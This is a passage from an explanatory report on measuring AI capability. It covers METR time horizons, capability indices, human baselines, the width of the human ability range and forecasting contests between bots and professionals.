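Researchers could now apply Regnault's test to an index of AI capability by dividing the benchmarks into two halves of similar content, fitting an index to each, and checking whether the gaps between models agree. The subject scores suggest that agreement would be poor if the halves differed in content. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, although Epoch AI puts both on the scale of the general index. But passing the test would only show that the index is consistent. Kelvin's scale also needed a theory that tied temperature to heat and work. Capability has no comparable theory, and may never have one if it is more like footballing ability than heat.

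### Grok 2 and Grok 3 on the index

For now, the index supports part of what Musk said about his two models. Grok 3 scores 8.3 points higher than Grok 2, and their intervals don't overlap, so Grok 3 is more capable on the tasks that benchmarks cover. If we accept Epoch AI's curve and its collection of benchmarks, the gap is about two-fifths as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

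The scores don't mean that Grok 3 is an order of magnitude more capable, because the index doesn't measure ratios of capability. The closest available measure is the ratio of two models' odds of success on a single benchmark. By Epoch AI's formula, an 8.3-point increase multiplies the odds by 1.9 on WeirdML and by 5.7 on ARC-AGI. It would multiply them by ten on any benchmark with a slope of 0.28, but on such a benchmark, going from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would multiply the odds by about 270.

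## Comparing by the length of task an AI system can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It uses the same logistic curve as the capability indices but measures difficulty in minutes of human working time. Minutes have a true zero, so ratios between horizons are meaningful. The horizon has already grown by more than Son's factor of 10,000, from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It is much less clear that this ratio of task lengths is also a ratio of capability.

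METR (2025) said it chose length because AI agents' failures seemed to come more from trouble stringing many steps together than from lacking the skill or knowledge for any single step.

### From timed people to a horizon

The measurement takes five steps.

1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite behind its figures up to May 2026 has 228 tasks, and the longest take people up to 30 hours.
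2. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
3. The AI system attempts each task, usually six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 percent.

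The curve is

*P*(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, this means that the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^α. Suppose α is 1 and the horizon is two hours. The odds are then 1 to 1 on a two-hour task, 2 to 1 on a one-hour task and 4 to 1 on a half-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 mean success 80 percent of the time, so the system's 80% horizon is half an hour. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, which implies a slope of about 0.8.

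A system's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. According to METR, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second try would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

Figures like "137 minutes" also make the human times look more precise than they are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, reports that METR had no valid human measurement for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

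### The latest figures and the ceiling of the suite

Epoch AI lists METR's results up to late 2025. These are some of them, with each model's average score on the tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 to 8 seconds | 10% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 9 to 34 minutes | 48% |
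| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes | 46 to 163 minutes | 65% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 67 to 271 minutes | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 109 to 1,225 minutes | 75% |

On a larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes (about 12 hours). The second figure is very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and the times humans take to complete them are more often guesses. When a system succeeds at almost every task, the results show that its horizon is long but give little indication of how long. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

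In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

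At that pace, horizons grow by one order of magnitude a year, which is faster than in the past. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A doubling every 210 days is a factor of 3.3 a year.

These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and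 the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. A proportional error that grows with task length would change that ratio. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled contractors, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

### Minutes or doublings

Even an exact ratio between two horizons needn't be a ratio of capability. Lewis, who doubts that AI capability has any good scale, uses the two Claude models to test whether capability is proportional to the horizon. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's is 426 minutes longer. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one version update would have been a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the update is about 1.3, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

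Other pairs of models give the same result, so the wide interval around Opus 4.6 does not explain it. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes, so the step from it to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all earlier progress. Any quantity that more than doubles in one step will show this pattern. That is acceptable for compute, because a training run can use more computation than all earlier runs combined. Lewis's test works only if we trust our rough sense of how large the gaps between models are. That sense seems trustworthy here, since hardly anyone who has used these models would say the latest update added more than all the progress before it.

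Lewis's explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. In its simplest form,

log *t* = difficulty − ability + chance.

If we measure difficulty and ability in base-10 logarithms, one more unit of difficulty makes a task take ten times as long, and one more unit of ability lets a person finish it in a tenth of the time. Psychologists who time people on tests find roughly this pattern. The times are approximately lognormal, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve, and more able people are faster by a constant factor. METR saw something similar when it gave contractors maintenance tasks from its own code. Its staff did the same tasks about ten times as fast, but they already knew the code, and few people would call them ten times as capable as the contractors.

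On this account, an AI system that improves by equal steps of difficulty keeps doubling its horizon. The exponential curve would then come from how people's working times vary between tasks, and AI progress could be steady. The scores in the table roughly fit this reading. From one row to the next, the score rises by about 4 to 9 percentage points for each doubling of the horizon, while the gain for each extra minute falls from about 5 points to 0.03. GPT-5's average score is 1.9 times GPT-4's, its odds of success are about 4 times as high, and its horizon is 26 times as long.

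Doublings are also equal steps in METR's own formula. With a slope of 0.8, doubling a system's horizon multiplies its odds of success by 1.7 on every task, whether the horizon goes from one minute to two or from one day to two.

Tasks don't get harder for AI as steadily with human time as the formula implies. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 AI systems with a flexible curve in place of the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also estimated each system's ability directly from its successes and failures, and the results almost exactly matched METR's original horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's published figures may therefore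 track ability on these tasks better than they track the length of task a system can complete.

### The case for time as the proper unit

Even if all this is true, minutes could still be the right unit. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can take over two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks takes over twice as much paid work with each task. We may also underestimate large gaps in capability. A sound with ten times the power seems only moderately louder because hearing compresses large ratios, and our impressions of capability could compress them too.

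METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers some support. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others had achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The two models came out about four months apart, and time horizons roughly double in that time. But this was a small pilot with a single task, and the similarity between the speedup and the growth in time horizons may well be a coincidence.

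A more basic problem with the argument from wages is that pay adds up across tasks, while horizons don't. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. An employer would pay for a thousand hours, but the work requires a horizon of only about one hour. The horizon measures the largest single job a system can do, so the value of a longer horizon depends on how easily the work can be split into smaller jobs. Suppose a system's horizon rises from 10 hours to 100. With a slope of 0.8, the success rate at a tax office with a thousand one-hour returns would rise from 86 to 98 percent. At an engineering firm with a single 50-hour job, the chance of success would rise from 22 to 64 percent. The same tenfold increase is worth different amounts to the two employers, and neither gets ten times as much useful work from the system.

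### What happens at higher reliability

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. In "Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?" (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how horizons shrink when the job demands more reliability. Suppose an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of completing the task then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *h* as the half-life:

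*P*(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

To succeed with probability *p*, the agent must keep to tasks no longer than

*t* = *h* · log₂(1/*p*).

| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | about 1/3 |
| 90% | about 1/7 |
| 99% | about 1/69 |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 |

On this model, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks 50 percent of the time, but could reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

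The model is a useful first approximation, but the horizons it predicts are probably too long. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, whereas METR measured 25 minutes. At 99%, it predicts 2 minutes, whereas extending METR's curve gives about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

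Differences between tasks are one likely reason for the gap. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on most two-hour tasks, whereas it would succeed about half the time on each if mistakes happened at random. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by one system at one task, and found that all the attempts ended the same way in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% if each attempt were independent. A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the success rate fall quickly at first, as the hard ones fail, and more slowly later. This makes the 80% horizon shorter than it would be with a constant failure rate.

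The required success rate can also affect which system ranks higher. If two systems followed Ord's model exactly, the ratio of their horizons would be the same at every success rate, so their ranking would never change. A small addition to the model can reverse the ranking. Suppose system A misunderstands one task in ten, whatever its length, and otherwise has a half-life of 200 minutes, while system B never misunderstands and has a half-life of 120 minutes.

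| Required success rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 170 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 80% | 34 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 95% | none | 9 minutes |

A is ahead at 50 percent and B at 80 percent. At 95 percent, A has no horizon at all, so no ratio exists.

METR's figures contain a case in which the leading system changes with the success rate. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 held the record at 50 percent, with 110 minutes against 91 for OpenAI's o3. At 80 percent, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record with 20 minutes. The change may be noise, since the intervals for Grok 4 and o3 overlap almost entirely. Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's original fit, in which every system has its own slope, with one in which all systems share a slope. The shared-slope fit does not allow systems to change places, yet on 11 of 12 measures it was better at predicting results left out of the fitting. Anyone choosing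 a system for work where mistakes have serious consequences should still compare systems at the reliability the work requires.

### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

If the task horizon has a constant doubling time, it grows by more minutes each year, so progress measured in minutes always accelerates. Asking whether AI progress has sped up therefore makes sense only on a specified scale, usually doublings of the horizon or points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

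Epoch AI found faster progress from 2024 onwards on both the index and METR's measure. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the models that set a new record on the index. The record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, which is about 90 percent faster. On METR's measure, it found that progress was 40 percent faster from October 2024. The timing roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

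The index result is based on only 17 record-setting models, and the 90 percent interval for the ratio of the two speeds runs from 1.3 to 3.1. In a longer analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics, but not on the WeirdML benchmark. It warns that progress may not have sped up in areas where answers are harder to check.

Lewis offers a rival explanation that the tests changed, which doesn't require the pace of progress to have changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and they have steeper slopes than older ones. METR's suite is similarly divided. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are single actions in software work, and most of the rest are longer projects made up of many actions.

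Longer projects magnify small improvements. If a system's success rate on a single action rises from 90 to 95 percent, its odds of success roughly double. On a project that requires 20 such actions in a row, its success rate rises from 12 to 36 percent and its odds quadruple. A system that improves at a constant pace will therefore seem to speed up when the tasks used to measure it change from single actions to long projects.

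Changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25 percent. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50 percent at a shorter task length. This suggests that a single curve does not describe both short and long tasks well.

The timing fits less well. GPT-4 already had a horizon of about five minutes in March 2023, far longer than single actions that take people seconds, and the break in METR's measure came a year and a half later. But such breaks are hard to date. Epoch AI's interval for the one in the index runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

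The WeirdML results don't show which account is right. Lewis would expect no acceleration there, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and no seam. Epoch AI points out that developers had not trained for the benchmark's format and that it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. A better test would run old and new models on one set of tasks with similar slopes across the whole range of difficulty. Until someone does that, the index and the time horizon shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence for an acceleration, since the same flaw may affect both.

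### What a horizon of eight hours says about a worker

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in a working day. METR says its human times describe someone new to the work, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, and an employee who knows the project might need far less time. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

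The contractors' own 50% horizon, measured by the same method, is about 1.5 hours, so Opus 4.6's is eight times as long. That doesn't make it eight times as good an engineer, because contractors may give up on a long task that is no longer worth their time, and an employee who has months to learn a project can finish work that a newcomer couldn't.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's chart as a hint that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work. For many jobs, the time a task takes a human may not be a good guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success at understanding videos, and another study that found a weak relation between human time and AI success across a broad range of paid work. AI also did badly on some of the more open-ended tasks in METR's November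 update. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR horizons for recent models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with what OpenAI and Google had reported about work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

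These factors are uncertain, because one side of the comparison is an extrapolation and real work includes tasks that nobody could complete. In Ord's model, the 80% horizon shrinks by almost half if one task in ten is impossible, and disappears if one in five is. Even a gap this large wouldn't change the ratios between models if it were the same factor for every model. Naam reports that it isn't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation from METR's chart. A model with ten times the horizon of its predecessor on METR's tasks may therefore have a much smaller lead on real work.

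## Which people AI is compared with, and how far apart people are

METR's time horizons depend on whose work it timed. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If METR had timed first-year students instead, most tasks would have counted as longer, and AI systems would have had longer horizons without performing any better.

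Any claim that AI has reached "human level" depends on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a particular group of people on the tasks given to an AI system. The baseline can change a lot depending on which people are tested and on their tools, time limit and pay.

### One task, two human levels

The clearest example comes from METR, whose staff finished a set of maintenance issues about ten times as fast as its contractors did. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives times for both groups on four of the issues, which took the staff 35 minutes in total and the contractors 356. On individual issues, the contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as the staff. One contractor's solution needed changes before METR could use it, so the real gap was probably somewhat larger.

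Part of the gap arose because contractors stopped to look up tools that the staff used every day. The AI models METR tested didn't need to look up the tools but had trouble navigating the wider codebase, so they didn't resemble either group. Their success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times predicted. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 93. OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, failed all eight attempts at it. With a slope of 0.8, METR's curve gives o1 an 84 percent chance of success if the issue counts as a 5-minute task and a 33 percent chance if it counts as a 93-minute one.

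On work like this, a 12-hour horizon measured in contractors' time would be a little over one hour in the staff's time. The ratio between the two is probably smaller on METR's main tasks, which need little background knowledge.

If the estimates of how long tasks take people are wrong by a factor that varies with task length, the ratios between AI models change, whereas a constant factor leaves them the same. METR probably ran into this problem when it tried its method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer would need. It counted the issues in the shortest category as 3.9 minutes each, but four of them took its contractors a geometric mean of 33 minutes. Two issues in the one-to-four-hour category took about as long as estimated. On METR's own tasks, o1's horizon was 6 times as long as Claude 3 Opus's, compared with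 62 times on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks differ as well, but METR thinks the annotators' low estimates for easy issues probably made the weaker models look worse.

### Time, tools and pay

The same people can perform at different levels depending on their incentives. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, but its bonuses gave them a reason to guess or give up early. This helps explain why their own time horizon was only 1.5 hours.

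Contractors also failed often enough to leave gaps in the data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that 61 percent of attempts at tasks in HCAST, METR's largest collection, succeeded, and that only 110 of its 189 tasks had at least one success. In the suite METR introduced in January 2026, 31 tasks have an estimated length of eight hours or more, and only five of those estimates come from timed human work. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says the average times would be about 25 percent longer with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean.

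The time limit can reverse a ranking. In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the agents. The experts could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

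In "Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency" (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues checked 115 human baselines against a list of good practices. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons, though developers often rely on them to call models superhuman. They recommend that researchers define the population they are comparing AI with, recruit enough people from it, give people and AI the same items and equivalent instructions, and report the uncertainty of the results. A claim about people in general would need a sample of the world's population, which evaluators rarely have.

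When only a few people take a test, their average is an imprecise estimate of human performance. Suppose five experts average 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average expert runs from about 61 to 99 percent, so a model that scores 90 could be well ahead of the average expert or well behind. With 50 experts, the interval would run from about 76 to 84 percent, and the model would be clearly ahead.

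*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks for much of the same information. Developers should state how they recruited participants, how many took part, what qualifications the participants had, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. Reporting these details lets readers see which people "human level" refers to, though it doesn't make a weak baseline stronger.

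### From the village idiot to Einstein

It would hardly matter which people AI was compared with if all people were about equally capable. In the essay "My Childhood Role Model" (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the differences between people are tiny on the scale of possible minds. He drew a line with a mouse and a chimpanzee on it, and put the village idiot and Einstein far to the right of both, at almost the same spot. People tend to imagine those two at opposite ends of the scale.

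His reason is that all people have brains of the same design. Complex organs depend on many genes working together, so they can evolve only if nearly everyone in the species has those genes. Differences between people are therefore small variations on that design. If he is right, an AI system that reached the level of the village idiot could pass Einstein soon afterwards, with little warning.

Critics reply that AI has often taken a long time to get from weak human play to champion level. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected the dates of this progress for several skills.

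| Skill | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human (2006) | 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner (about 1956) | About the best human (1994) | 38 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Above the best human (2017) | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

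The dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from a graph that gives no source. Its final date is when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating. Using Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov as the final date would give 40 years instead. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies on a match in which the program Chinook and the champion Marion Tinsley drew six games before Tinsley withdrew due to illness. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses informed guesses about early programs. None of these problems could reduce the estimates from decades to months, but the image recognition figure from AI Impacts (2020) shows that some ranges take far less time to cross.

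If AI took many years to cross the human range, that could mean the range is wide or that AI was improving slowly. Chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, so they improved almost as fast while crossing the human range as they did after passing it.

### How the unit decides the width

Much of this dispute depends on which unit is used. AI Impacts gives chess ratings of 800 for a beginner, 1,500 for an average player, 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 3,558 for the best program of 2020. The strengths and expected scores below follow from the Elo formula. The last column divides the human range, from beginner to Carlsen, by the program's lead over Carlsen.

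| Unit | Beginner | Average player | Carlsen | Program | Human range ÷ program's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo points | 800 | 1,500 | 2,882 | 3,558 | 3.1 |
| Strength, with a beginner at 1 | 1 | 56 | 160,000 | 7.9 million | 0.02 |
| Expected score against an average player | 1.7% | 50% | 99.96% | 99.999% | 2,900 |

Measured in strength, the whole human range is about a fiftieth of the program's lead over Carlsen, which resembles Yudkowsky's line. In Elo points, the human range is three times as wide as the lead, and in expected score the lead almost disappears. All three measures put the four players in the same order. The comparison between Carlsen and the program is approximate because people and programs mostly play in separate pools. Traditional Go ranks would give a different answer, since the steps between the top ranks seem to be smaller than those lower down.

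The unit also affects where the average player falls between a beginner and Carlsen. The gap between the average player and Carlsen is twice the gap between a beginner and the average player in Elo points, about equal to it in expected score, and about 2,900 times as large in strength. Someone who says that the best are "orders of magnitude" further from the average than the worst are has probably converted logarithms back into multiples without noticing that this changes the answer.

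Even a perfect unit of chess skill couldn't be used to test Yudkowsky's main claim. He compares the range among people with the distance between people and chimpanzees, but chimpanzees can't play chess. The first complete chess program played at about the level of a human beginner, so chess programs don't provide measurements below the human range either. Chess ratings also reflect years of practice, so they don't isolate differences in brain design, which his argument is about.

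In a 1960s experiment, animals and people had to learn to pick the odd one out of several objects. Chimpanzees needed 1,310 trials, children aged four to six needed 760, and the fastest people needed 138. The gap between the children and the fastest people (622 trials) is about as large as the gap between the chimpanzees and the children (550 trials), and three times as large in orders of magnitude. This goes against Yudkowsky's picture, but the experiment tested only one simple task, and part of the gap between people is due to age.

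Other evidence favours a narrow range. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler looked at abilities and traits with natural units. He found that the highest person in a thousand usually had only two or three times as much as the lowest. Small differences in ability can still produce a large difference in results when a job needs several abilities at once. If a result is the product of five abilities and one person has three times as much of each as another, their results differ by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, which is more than two orders of magnitude.

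For current AI, a gap between people matters in practice because of how long systems would take to cross it. On METR's maintenance issues, the gap between contractors and staff was a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. AI systems would cross it in about a year if their time horizons double every 3.6 months, or in almost two years at the older pace of one doubling every 210 days.

### People on a scale built for AI

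In August 2026, researchers tried to measure such gaps by adding people to the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single axis worked badly. Most people score near the top on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The researchers therefore gave each test taker four abilities instead of one. In simplified form, their model is

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) · σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ − *d*),

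where the *a*'s are the test taker's abilities, the *w*'s are how much each ability counts on the benchmark, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *g* is the score one would get by guessing. They included nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of domain experts. The method is Bayesian, which means that it starts from prior assumptions and yields a range of plausible values for every ability.

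Only 6 percent of the possible scores existed, so the assumptions mattered a great deal. Ordinary people are mostly tested on easy benchmarks and experts on hard ones, so few tests connect the tiers. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The researchers therefore required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees to be at least as good as their members. They also assumed that each new model in a family would probably improve on the last. The ranking of experts above generalists is therefore built into the index, which estimates only the size of the gap.

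| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Advanced science and mathematics questions | Above every tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long practical tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older question sets | Unknown, because nobody had run the newest models on these tests |

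The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single axis did, which is good evidence that people and models can't all be placed on one axis. The positions of the human tiers are much less certain. On the science axis, every model since 2023 ranks above every group of people, including committees of experts. That ranking is hard to believe as a measure of general scientific ability, because broad recall helps on the tests and a domain expert knows only one part of the field. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6 percent and experts scored 81.2 percent.

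The other problem is that two different placements of the human tiers fitted the scores equally well. Six of the ten final runs agreed on the positions in the table. The other four found the same axes, but in them the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence and were about to pass every human tier in agentic capabilities. The positions of the best models hardly changed, so better data on people would help more than better data on models, especially for agentic work, where the human tiers depend on a handful of measurements.

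### A contest on shared questions

A direct contest needs far fewer assumptions. Suppose that a score is the sum of the contestant's ability *a*, the easiness *e* of the questions, and chance. If A and B take separate tests, the expected difference between their scores is

(*a*ₐ − *a*ᵦ) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂),

and nobody can tell from the scores how much of it comes from the questions. If they answer the same questions, the last bracket is zero. Chance remains, but more questions reduce it.

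Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs such contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots forecast the same 99 questions about coming events, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions and combined each group's forecasts into one. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, and the answers couldn't have been in their training data because the events hadn't happened yet.

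The bots' score against the professionals is positive if the bots forecast better and negative if they forecast worse.

| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots' probability was 18 percent lower than the professionals', and a score of −0.26 means it was 0.3 percent lower. The contest therefore measures how far apart the two groups are as well as which is ahead, though only in the accuracy of their forecasts.

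The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 was far too small to show which team was better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a *p*-value of 0.935, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 93.5 percent of the time if the two teams were equally good. The teams could still differ in skill. In spring, the 95 percent interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better by a few points. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

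The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. However, some of the benchmark's questions come with a market price that forecasters can see. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the price they saw. Two forecasters can therefore look equally good partly because both stay close to the market.

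Even when people and bots answer the same questions, the result depends on which people and which bots are compared. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot, while others finished below some bots. The ten best bots almost tied with the team of professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost to that team by 12 points per question.

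## Comparing by how few people could do the same

We can avoid choosing a human baseline by comparing an AI system with everyone and asking how many people could do what it does. If one person in 1,000 can solve a problem and one in 10,000 can solve a harder one, success at the second is an order of magnitude rarer. This factor of ten is a real ratio because it compares numbers of people, and it doesn't depend on a choice of curve or unit.

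The ADeLe Team designed its 18 scales so that about a tenth as many people can do the tasks at each level as at the level below. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues described the method in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026.

### How questions and models get their levels

Every question has a level from 0 (no demand) to 5+ on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unusual the question is, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. A puzzle about which groups overlap might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

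OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned levels to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using a written rubric for each scale with three examples per level. Five of the researchers checked its ratings by rating 50 questions per scale themselves. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 usually counts as good, the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.83. After they settled their differences, their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.86.

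A model gets its level on a scale as follows.

1. The model answers all the questions.
2. The researchers keep the questions that have no higher level on any other scale, and calculate the model's success rate at each level.
3. They fit a falling logistic curve to these rates. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve passes through 50 percent.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, that percentage would fall below 40, but the model's success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. The ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the designer includes. Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

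*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out a weakness in the second step. Suppose a question is at level 4 for mathematics and level 3 for natural science, and a model is excellent at mathematics but knows hardly any science. The model will probably get the question wrong, and the method will count the wrong answer as evidence of weaker mathematical ability.

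### What the levels predict

Zhou and colleagues tested the scales by using them to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. For each of 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1, they trained a simple statistical program that used only the question's 18 levels and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this program with two others that used the text of the question.

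The figures below give the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss would score 0.5.

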